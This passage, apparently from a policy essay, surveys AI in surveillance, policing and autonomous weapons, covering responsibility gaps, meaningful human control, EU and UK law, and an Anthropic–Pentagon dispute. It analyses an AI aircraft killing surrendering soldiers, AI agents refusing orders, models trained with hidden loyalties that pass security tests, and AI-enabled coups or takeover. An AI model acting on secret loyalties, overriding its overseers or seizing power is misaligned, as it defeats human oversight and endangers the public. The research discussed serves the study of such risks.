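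A perfect detector might also deter people from lawful reading. Reading Wikipedia was legal, and Penney knew of no evidence that anyone had faced prosecution for it. He thinks readers feared something vaguer, such as officials labelling them deviant. Accuracy would reassure them only if they believed in it. People who fully trusted the detector would have much less reason to avoid an article on dirty bombs, though some would still dislike being watched.

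American courts have given such fears little weight. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, decided a few months before the disclosures, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the agency's surveillance because the harm was too speculative. Penney hopes figures like his will help later plaintiffs show an objective injury.

### No crime and no civil disobedience

Making it impossible to break the law also makes it impossible to break a bad law. The legal scholar Michael Rich (2013) examines this problem in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, which discusses "impossibility structures", government measures that aim to make a crime practically impossible for everyone, without any court first finding that a particular person is dangerous. Rich says these structures mean that people "can't" do something, whereas ordinary law tells them that they "shouldn't". One example would be a device that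 brakes at red lights, if the government required it in every car. A red-light camera doesn't qualify, because it works by making drivers expect a fine. Similarly, a law that put a breath-test lock in every new car would create an impossibility structure, but a judge who orders a convicted drunk driver to fit one is using an ordinary penalty.

He takes the benefits of prevention seriously. It spares victims, saves the cost of trials and prisons, and protects offenders' families from the damage that imprisonment does. A device that treats all drivers alike also gives police less room to pick on some of them.

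But some crimes have improved the law. Civil rights protesters held sit-ins that the authorities treated as trespass, and opponents of the Vietnam War burned their draft cards. Mildred and Richard Loving overturned Virginia's ban on interracial marriage by challenging their convictions under it. Convictions under Texas's laws against flag burning and gay sex likewise led to cases in which the Supreme Court struck those laws down. A perfect detector would have prevented all these offences and the court cases that followed. Rich adds that the public would no longer see most enforcement. A trial lets the public argue about whether a law is just, but people who find that they can no longer do something may not know that the government is responsible.

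One reply is to use the detector only for crimes such as murder, which nobody needs to commit to show that the law is unjust. Courts can also sometimes hear a challenge from a person who intends to break a law but hasn't done so yet. Restricting the detector to such crimes seems to answer the objection as long as the restriction lasts. Rich worries that it wouldn't, because a public that had grown comfortable with one well-designed structure might examine the next less carefully.

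Michael Rich doesn't oppose all perfect prevention of crime. He considers drunk driving the most promising case, since it killed more than 10,000 Americans in 2009 and a sensor could measure the alcohol in a driver's breath or skin. In a newspaper article quoted in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, he accepts perfect prevention for offences that require no guilty intention. For most others, he considers it a threat to freedom of thought, "even when those thoughts turn to crime". This objection applies especially to a perfect detector. Someone buying fertiliser may be gardening or preparing a bombing, so a detector that never confused the two would have to identify what the buyer was thinking.

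### When only a machine is looking

The best defence of a detector that never makes mistakes is that no human being would ever see what innocent people do. This defence assumes that privacy is at stake only when a person looks at the data. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in a *Washington Post* article, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005), that a computer can't invade anyone's privacy by collecting and sorting data, because it isn't sentient. He added that it protects privacy by keeping most of the material away from intelligence officers.

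American law already contains a version of this argument. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff during a lawful traffic stop isn't a search that needs its own justification, because it reveals only drugs that nobody has a right to possess. Justice David Souter dissented, arguing that the law wrongly treats drug dogs as infallible.

In *Surveillance by Algorithm* (2014), the security researcher Bruce Schneier answered the claim with a different comparison to a dog. People don't mind undressing in front of a dog because it won't remember the details or tell anyone, but a computer may do both. Whoever controls the records can later decide to read what no human has read so far, and the person they concern can't prevent it. A detector that immediately deleted everything except its alerts would avoid much of this problem.

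Sorting by machine can do harm, though Posner may be right that it doesn't invade privacy on its own. A machine can keep someone off a flight even if it stores nothing and no human reads the data. The people who stopped reading about terrorism in 2013 did so although, presumably, no official had looked at most of them. The line between machine reading and human reading has also become less clear since Posner wrote. He had in mind computers that searched for names and phone numbers. A language model can now read years of someone's messages and describe their politics in a paragraph. An officer who sees only that paragraph hasn't read the messages, but has learned much of what was private in them.

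### Drivers flagged by their routes

An Associated Press investigation, carried in PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025), revealed that the US Border Patrol uses cameras across the country to record the number plates of millions of drivers. An algorithm flags vehicles according to where they came from, where they were going and which route they took. Some of the cameras were hidden in ordinary traffic equipment, and the agency could also use plate data from other police forces and private companies, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025). Federal agents sometimes alert local police to a flagged car, and some of the stops have led to searches and arrests. The agency says the programme is legal, while law scholars quoted in SAN's *Border Patrol using predictive intelligence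 program to track Americans’ ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* call it "dragnet surveillance".

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams" at the Department of Homeland Security were flagging people for stops and searches because of their "financial activity patterns". Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, cites the report as an example of what he calls synthetic suspicion, in which AI creates the justification for police action. He also describes ELITE, a tool Palantir built for immigration officers that gives addresses a confidence score. An officer testified that a raid had followed an ELITE lead, but he didn't know what data the recommendations came from.

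The word "synthetic" is partly misleading. Unlike the numbers in the prison yard, a driver's route is individual evidence by Thomson's test, because smuggling would explain why a smuggler took a roundabout road near the border. It may be very weak evidence, since a visit to a cousin would explain the same route, and its strength depends on how many innocent people drive that way. Police officers have always drawn conclusions like this from what they saw on the road, but software can now draw them about millions of people, and the officer who makes the stop may no longer know the reasons.

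The driver may not learn them either. A letter from Senator Markey's office to the agency describes officers stopping flagged vehicles on a pretext. Laperruque calls this practice parallel construction, in which police build a separate justification for a stop and conceal what prompted it. In the cases he discusses, the true reason came out only through drivers' inquiries and court proceedings. This is the hidden enforcement that Rich feared. Secrecy does spare people the chilling effect of cameras they have never heard of, but it also stops drivers from contesting an alert. Without such challenges, outsiders would struggle to find out whether the algorithm was usually right, let alone perfect.

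Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, also warns that people may never know that a security system has profiled them. In an interview reported in Oostrom-Kwok's *How AI is reshaping counter-terrorism and why human oversight matters*, he calls for specific laws, effective human control and algorithms that officials can explain, to allow people to "complain and to seek effective remedies". ICCT connects this concern to the law on reasonable suspicion, which traditionally required objective information about a particular person's behaviour. Software that searches for unusual patterns may flag people merely for differing from the average, and they cannot dispute the reasons if nobody can say what they were.

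Saul would rather strengthen the rules than halt development of the technology. A perfect detector would remove some of his concerns, such as biased data and false alerts, but the right to an explanation would still matter because a government could wrongly believe its detector was perfect. The Border Patrol programme, as reported, fails his test because a driver who is told only about a minor traffic offence can't challenge the algorithm that chose the car. A system that told drivers the real reason and let them dispute it before a judge might pass.

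## The case for use under human control and law

Many governments, and many of the lawyers who criticise them, think AI tools are useful in this work and that most of the harm comes from careless or secret use, as when a force buys untested software or an officer treats an alert as proof. They reject the arguments both for handing the work to machines and for giving up the tools. If they are right, rules can remove much of the harm and keep most of the benefit.

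The law has long allowed other intrusive methods within limits. A wiretap records innocent people as well as suspects, yet most democracies allow it for serious crimes, for a limited time and with a warrant. People who hold the middle position see no reason to treat software differently. A facial recognition alert can lead to an armed arrest, or to an officer rechecking two photographs and asking a polite question, depending mostly on officers' instructions. Under this position, a government can license most uses and still ban a few that no supervision would make acceptable.

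### Liberty's eight demands

*Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition from the British human rights organisation Liberty, shows what this position requires in practice. Before using a system, police would have to tell the public about it, follow binding rules on what data goes into it, and submit it to independent testing. Testing would continue afterwards, and the government would ban any system that proved unsafe or discriminatory. Officers would learn how the software works, where it fails and what the law expects of them. Every decision made with AI would have a traceable record and a named person accountable for it. Anyone affected would have a right to know and to challenge the decision, and an independent regulator would enforce all these requirements.

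Liberty calls predictive policing algorithms discriminatory, but the list doesn't ban any type of tool outright. It would still rule out many practices, such as the US Border Patrol's pretext stops, which would violate the right to know. The demand for a record of "how decisions were reached" could exclude much more, depending on what it means. Police can easily log the score, the threshold and the officer's reasons, but it is much harder to explain why a neural network gave one face a score of 63 and another 58. A rule that required such an explanation might exclude most modern facial recognition.

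The demand for a named, accountable human sounds like the simplest of the eight. Philosophers have found it the hardest to satisfy.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can cause harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. The manufacturer or operator of a machine normally answers for what it does, but it is unfair to blame people for something they could neither foresee nor prevent. If a machine learns, its manufacturer and operator may be unable to predict its behaviour, even in principle. Society would then have to stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility leave nobody to answer for some harms.

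In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The aircraft makes no targeting error, and its orders are clear. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

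Sparrow doubts that programmers can fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target. They may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and even if they didn't, a system that learns from experience will make choices they didn't program. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Blaming the commanding officer seems more reasonable, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more a weapon does, the more the officer is blamed for decisions that someone or something else made. As for blaming the machine itself, Sparrow argues that punishment makes sense only for a being that can suffer, in a way that would move us to pity if it turned out to be innocent, and he doesn't expect machines to meet that condition.

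He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but can't fully answer for them, and whose commanders don't fully control them. He also holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, as a minimum of respect for the enemy. He therefore concludes that it would be wrong to use these weapons at all.

The argument depends heavily on how much the machine decides. Sparrow put the autonomous weapons of 2007 in the same class as artillery, and a present-day drone that homes in on anything shaped like a tank probably belongs there too. Its individual errors are hard to predict, but the officer who launches it knows there will be some. Decision-support systems raise the problem less obviously. A fighter pilot whose display labels other aircraft as friend or foe makes the final decision on whether to fire. If software produced the wrong label, Sparrow doubts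 that the pilot is the right person to blame.

He thinks that requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the gap for a while, but that armed forces would come under pressure to drop the requirement. Air combat may leave less time than a person needs to decide. Enemies can jam the radio link between a weapon and its supervisor. And once one country fields weapons that attack without approval, the others have a strong reason to do the same.

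### Tracking and tracing

Many people hope that meaningful human control will close the gap in responsibility. The British campaign group Article 36 promoted the principle in the debate about weapons, arguing that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Diplomats took up the phrase before anyone had explained in detail what it required.

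In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to explain what such control requires. They first point out that a person in the loop may control nothing that matters, for example if they only press a button whenever a light comes on. They then adapt a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who can't go out to help a stranger in the street has an excuse, because they see the reason to help but can't act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat software and weapons as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

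The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. For example, it should detect any children at the target and not report children who aren't there. A good test record doesn't prove that a system meets this condition. In one example, an image classifier learned to separate wolves from huskies perfectly, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The system doesn't have to be infallible, but someone must decide how reliable it needs to be for its purpose.

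The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. This person needn't be at the controls when something goes wrong. Drunk drivers may be in no state to make responsible choices when they crash, but we trace their responsibility back to the decision to drink. Responsibility for a weapon can similarly lie with an officer who should have checked it before the mission, or with a designer who made it too difficult to check.

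A police stop may begin with a facial recognition alert. The reason for the stop is that the passer-by is the wanted man, so the camera, software and officer together must let him go if he isn't. Software may not manage this alone, given the false matches in the National Physical Laboratory's test. The officer can correct such errors by comparing the two pictures, provided he or she is prepared to conclude that the machine is wrong. The commander who authorised the operation is the obvious person to satisfy the tracing condition, as long as that commander knows the error rate at the chosen threshold and expects to answer for a wrongful arrest. However, the supplier might know the error rate but think arrests are the police's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but believes the software is nearly perfect. Nobody would then meet both halves of the condition, and there would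 be a responsibility gap even though everyone acted in good faith. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same failure between the programmers of a weapon and the officers who deploy it.

A drone might search a ten-kilometre square and attack any rocket launcher it finds, without asking for further approval. It could meet the tracking condition by recognising a family sheltering beside a launcher and holding its fire. It could also do so if the commander had good grounds for believing that the square contained no civilians, for example because it was far out at sea. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the equivalent point about self-driving cars, which don't need to recognise cyclists if the two have separate lanes. On this account, a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if no human approves the individual attack. That contradicts Peter Asaro, who holds that a person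 must judge each case.

They are much less confident about tracing. Before launching such a drone, a general would have to judge, among other things, whether it could comply with the laws of war in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. They doubt that commanders can currently do all this just because official procedures require it. Wood, writing about the military, is more optimistic. He argues that limits set before launch on where and how a weapon operates can preserve clear lines of responsibility even when nobody supervises it afterwards.

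Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack still has meaningful control of it in this sense, and there is no gap in accountability because it is clear whom to prosecute.

### When the human is only there for show

The philosopher Linda Eggert thinks people expect too much of meaningful human control. Its advocates hope it will make weapons comply with the law, protect human dignity and ensure that someone is responsible. Eggert replies that the laws of war permit some killing that is morally wrong, including the incidental killing of civilians by the side with no just cause, so having a human enforce those laws doesn't make an attack right. She adds that a human decision doesn't guarantee respect for dignity, because people can be cruel in war. On responsibility, she argues that punishment requires a guilty individual,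 but a state can owe victims compensation even when no individual is to blame.

Eggert does see one real use for meaningful human control. If a person could and should have stopped the machine, the harm is attributable to that person's wrongful omission. But this requires someone who can intervene after the weapon is switched on, and waiting for that person to act removes the speed that made the weapon attractive. Eggert suspects that demanding meaningful human control amounts to demanding a ban on autonomous weapons. Her conclusion follows from defining control as control in real time, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count decisions made before launch. A treaty that used the phrase without choosing between these meanings would leave the main dispute unresolved.

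A blunter criticism is that the human is often there for appearances. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how good its products are for the environment. They point out that some legal protections apply only to fully automated decisions. The safeguards in the EU's general data protection law, for example, cover decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can escape them by adding a person. They also quote the researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. Gaube and colleagues, who favour human oversight, likewise warn that poor design can give people responsibility without the power to prevent anything.

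This is a serious objection to rules that require only human review, but less so to rules like Liberty's, which also require training, testing and an outside regulator. Experiments can test whether trained reviewers with enough time catch the machine's errors. If they mostly don't, the middle position loses its main safeguard.

### What European law forbids, and when

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed attempt to turn the middle position into law. It bans a few uses of AI and sets conditions on those it classes as high-risk, including many in policing.

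One ban covers predicting that a particular person will commit a crime, if the prediction rests solely on profiling or a personality assessment. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" greatly limits the ban, and forecasts of where burglaries will happen generally fall outside it. A European force that scored individual drivers as likely smugglers from their movements alone would probably break the rule, since EU law counts automated analysis of someone's movements as profiling. But the Act's preamble exempts software that predicts where illegal goods are, for example from known trafficking routes, so a force could try to keep such a system by describing it as a search for drugs.

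Another provision bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

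Even then, national law must allow it, and the police may look only for specific people. A judge or an independent authority has to approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they ask for it within 24 hours, and they must stop and delete the data if approval is refused. The Metropolitan Police deployment in Wood Green, with thousands of people on its watchlist, would almost certainly be illegal under these rules.

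Under the Act's two-person check, nobody may act on a biometric identification by a high-risk system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This is more demanding than the oversight most police forces practise, but governments can exempt the police and border authorities by law if they consider the check disproportionate.

The check isn't yet in force. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They delay the main duties for this group of high-risk systems by 16 months, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

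| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality | In force since February 2025 |
| Ban on live facial recognition by police, with exceptions | In force since February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI | In force since August 2026 |
| Human oversight, risk management and data quality for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
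| Two-person check on biometric matches | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Independent approval for many retrospective face searches for a suspect | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Military, defence and national security uses | Outside the Act |

The prohibitions apply, but most of the rules about supervising permitted systems do not yet. The law is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an official timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". Her complaint is the opposite of Liberty's. She thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the delay does not reduce those requirements.

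The last row of the table matters most for counter-terrorism. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who built it. The Act doesn't apply to a face-matching program that a domestic intelligence service uses exclusively for national security, but it does apply if the police use the same program to look for a robber. The agencies that disclose least about their systems therefore have the fewest duties under the Act, although national law and human rights law still bind them.

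### Britain's patchwork

Britain isn't bound by the AI Act and expanded its use of live facial recognition without a specific law for it. Police in England and Wales have relied on their general common law powers and on statutes covering data protection, human rights and equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully against Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face the cameras had probably scanned twice. The court objected that the force's policies gave individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras, and that the force hadn't done enough to check whether the software was biased. It didn't find the intrusion disproportionate.

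Detailed policies like that of British Transport Police are partly a response to this judgment. They make decisions more predictable, but a force writes its own policy and can change it. The Metropolitan Police have since successfully defended their policy in a judicial review. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies, including when police should be able to use them, who should authorise their use and whether a new body should oversee it. This is close to what Liberty wants, at least in form. Much depends on whether authorisation comes from outside the police, as in the EU, or from a more senior officer.

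### Weapons and the word "appropriate"

Armed forces fall outside all of these rules. They must obey the laws of war, which require every weapon and method to comply with existing legal obligations. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* points out that those laws don't explicitly require human control. Any further duty has to come from a country's own policy or a new agreement.

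The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is the most developed national policy on autonomous weapons. Under the January 2023 text, senior officials must review most of these weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The directive also requires realistic testing. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request operator input.

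That last requirement resembles the tracking condition, and the rules on training and testing serve a similar purpose to tracing. The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is looser because the text never defines "appropriate". American officials have explained at UN meetings that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgement in deciding when, where and how to use a weapon without controlling each shot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept that only if somebody really understood what the weapon would do, but a commander could satisfy the directive's wording with much less understanding.

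The directive is an internal policy, so a secretary of defense can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The president ordered an update in June 2026, and the deadline fell in early September. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company sought its own assurances about autonomous weapons.

International talks have moved slowly. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles. Later drafts would prohibit weapons that can't be used lawfully and regulate the rest, requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, without resolving the disagreement between them.

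The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 166 states voted in December 2024 for a resolution to continue work on the subject, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. But General Assembly resolutions aren't legally binding. The group's mandate, which ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026, was only to produce elements of a possible instrument, and it left open whether that instrument would be legally binding. Even if the group had agreed on all the elements, states would still have had to negotiate the treaty itself.

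The two leading military powers in AI have committed themselves to less. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written summary of their meeting. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two years later. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks,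 so neither government has a text to hold the other to. Even a promise that humans will be "involved" could be met by an officer who approves whatever the software proposes.

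## The case that the main danger is whoever commands the system

Rules on human control restrain officers, commanders and suppliers. They do much less to restrain a leader who wants to misuse the system, because that leader appoints the commanders and may be able to rewrite the rules. Some critics therefore worry less about how often the software is wrong than about who commands it. Their argument starts from the fact that no ruler so far has been able to police a country or fight a war alone.

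### People who can refuse

East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, in a country of 16 million, and relied on many more informers. On 9 October that year, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Local officials and commanders had prepared to use force but held their men back. Two years later, hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and wanted a KGB special unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

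An officer's refusal doesn't always stop an order. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities arrested him, and the troops went in under another commander. But a ruler who thinks many officers might refuse has to be careful about what to order.

If AI software reads people's messages and picks the suspects, and machines do the guarding and shooting, a ruler needs the cooperation of far fewer people. Accuracy and obedience, which most people want from these systems, then become dangerous. Software that can find nine out of ten bomb plotters may be able to find nine out of ten strike organisers, whereas an inaccurate system would waste the secret police's time. Safeguards that make the software more reliable don't reduce this danger and could increase it.

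The argument is mostly about the future, because today's systems still need officers to make arrests, crews to maintain drones and engineers to run data centres, and any of them can refuse. But these people can be replaced gradually. An agency that replaces its analysts with software, for example, has already lost the people most likely to notice if a new list of suspects consisted of journalists.

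### Flock and function creep

A surveillance system can also gain new uses without a change of ruler. Flock Safety, founded in Atlanta in 2017, sells cameras that photograph passing vehicles and record their number plates, make and colour. Many of its early customers were homeowners' associations worried about theft. Thousands of police departments later signed up, and they can share access to their cameras with one another, so an officer in one state can search for a car in many others.

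In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that search records from Flock's camera network included more than 4,000 searches that state and local police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. The immigration service had no contract with Flock for such access. The same month the site reported that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman, giving the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Documents that emerged later showed that deputies had opened a "death investigation" and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. In November 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests.

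Flock replies that its customers own the data and decide who may search it. It described the Texas search as an attempt to find a woman who might be in danger. In August 2025 its chief executive, Garrett Langley, acknowledged that the company had run trials with two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, to combat human trafficking and fentanyl. He said Flock had communicated poorly about the trials, and he paused them. The company also introduced filters to block searches for purposes a state prohibits, such as immigration enforcement in Illinois.

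Few people would object if cameras bought to catch car thieves helped to find a murderer. Function creep becomes a problem when the people who approved a system would have rejected the new purpose. A town council that bought cameras to deal with break-ins never voted on letting officers in Texas use them for abortion searches. Flock is right that police officers chose these uses, but the company built the network that let them search so far beyond their own towns. Its filters depend largely on the reason an officer types in, so they are much better at stopping a careless officer than a dishonest one. The search logs did provide some oversight, since journalists found these cases by reading them.

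### Three routes to a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that if AI became better than human experts at most of the work of governing and fighting, a very small group, perhaps even one person, could seize power, including in an established democracy. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview about the paper, begins with coups staged without AI, which the political scientist Naunihal Singh has described as coordination problems. Most soldiers want to end up on the winning side, so the plotters have to convince them that everyone else is going along. AI could make much of that persuasion unnecessary.

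The first route to a coup is through AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. A president or general replaces staff with AI systems for ordinary reasons such as cost, speed and fewer casualties. Each replacement may be legal. But if all the systems obey the person at the top, that person can eventually order them to ignore a court or surround a parliament, and too few humans are left in the chain of command to stop it. Davidson and his colleagues want rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, and want governments to set principles for their own use of AI before they depend on it. For example, a military system could answer to several officials, so that no one person could redirect it.

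Secret loyalties offer a second route, which doesn't require a country's leader to be involved. The head of an AI company, or an employee with enough access, could train a model to behave normally while secretly serving them. If the model passed its security tests, the armed forces might install it in robots or command systems, where it would act for that person when the right moment came. If it also helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. It might not need to control the whole army, since small forces have carried out successful coups when other units stood aside.

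The proposed remedies are technical audits for hidden loyalties, security that prevents anyone from secretly altering a model's training, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. The last is probably the easiest to carry out. It would limit how much of the army a corrupted model controlled, though it wouldn't detect the corruption. It works less well if the suppliers all build on the same model.

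On the third route, a few people have exclusive access to a system much more capable than anyone else's. They might use it to break into computers, design weapons, plan strategy or persuade the public, and gather power until no institution can resist them. For a long time this might look like unusual success in business or politics. To prevent it, Davidson and his colleagues propose strengthening outside oversight of AI companies and sharing the most capable systems with several parties, so that the people checking a government or company have tools as good as its own.

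Sharing a system that can find weaknesses in software is risky because criminals can use it too. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its new Mythos model to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work, after briefing senior US officials. Limiting access was a reasonable precaution against hackers, but it left one company to decide who could use the model, which is the kind of concentration of control the paper warns about.

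Nobody has yet staged an AI-enabled coup, so the case rests on reasoning about how power works. A reader replying to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that anyone who seized power this way would have to trust the AI and would have few humans to help control it, so a system with aims of its own could easily take power instead. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but history doesn't suggest that people who attempt coups are especially cautious.

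### Software that refuses

If AI replaces soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, one answer is to build AI that can refuse them too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law, where agents are systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. The agents would have legal duties, as people and companies do, without gaining legal rights. Punishing the user after an agent breaks the law may not be enough, particularly if the user is a government that controls the prosecutors.

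*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them official powers. If a police chief told such an agent to read the messages of every opposition politician without a warrant, it would refuse. The chief could still assign the job to human officers, but would have to find some who were willing, which restores the old check on the chief's power.

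However, someone has to decide what the law is. A US executive order of February 2025 made the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on all executive branch employees. An agent that had to accept those interpretations would stop very little that a president wanted to do. In 2002 government lawyers approved waterboarding, and an agent that deferred to them would have approved it too. The agent could instead predict how a court would rule, but courts may take years to decide, and they disagree with one another.

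A narrower rule would be easier to apply. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, except for patently illegal ones, such as an order to commit a crime. Under a similar rule, an AI agent would refuse only clearly illegal orders and refer doubtful ones to a judge. That would probably stop it from firing on a peaceful crowd, but a careful leader could still accomplish a lot with orders of doubtful legality.

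Requiring AI agents to obey the law doesn't protect people from bad laws. In 1933, Germany's parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament's consent. An agent that obeyed whatever law was in force would have obeyed those laws too. Human refusal is valuable partly because people sometimes reject legal orders. Designers could give agents a few principles that override the law, but they would then be choosing those principles for everyone else.

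A machine's refusal to follow orders can also be a form of unaccountable power. Soldiers decide separately, and a court martial can judge each of them. If an army runs on a single model, whoever trained that model has in effect decided for every soldier. A mistaken refusal could leave a country undefended, and a deliberate one could be a coup. To reduce this risk, a legislature could write and publish the rules, and the model could be allowed to decline and report an order, but not to sabotage it or prevent humans from carrying it out.

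In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that obedience to law can be durably built into AI systems, and cites research on AI alignment, which tries to make these systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. An agent might appear law-abiding without being so. This objection also weakens the plan for a dictator's army of machines, because anyone who can't make a model reliably obey the law may not be able to make it reliably obey a dictator either. The two tasks aren't equally hard, though, because "Do what this man says" is a much simpler instruction than a country's legal code.

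### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company may refuse to let the military use its AI for certain purposes. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of general-purpose AI models that US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those two prohibitions in place, the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical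 means of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

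Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

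The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out where necessary. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do business with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying it, told Amodei in an email about a new draft of the contract, "I think we are very close here."

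Michael's memorandum argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and accused the company of demanding a role in approving operational decisions. According to Michael's later account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. If they proposed this, the worry is understandable, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

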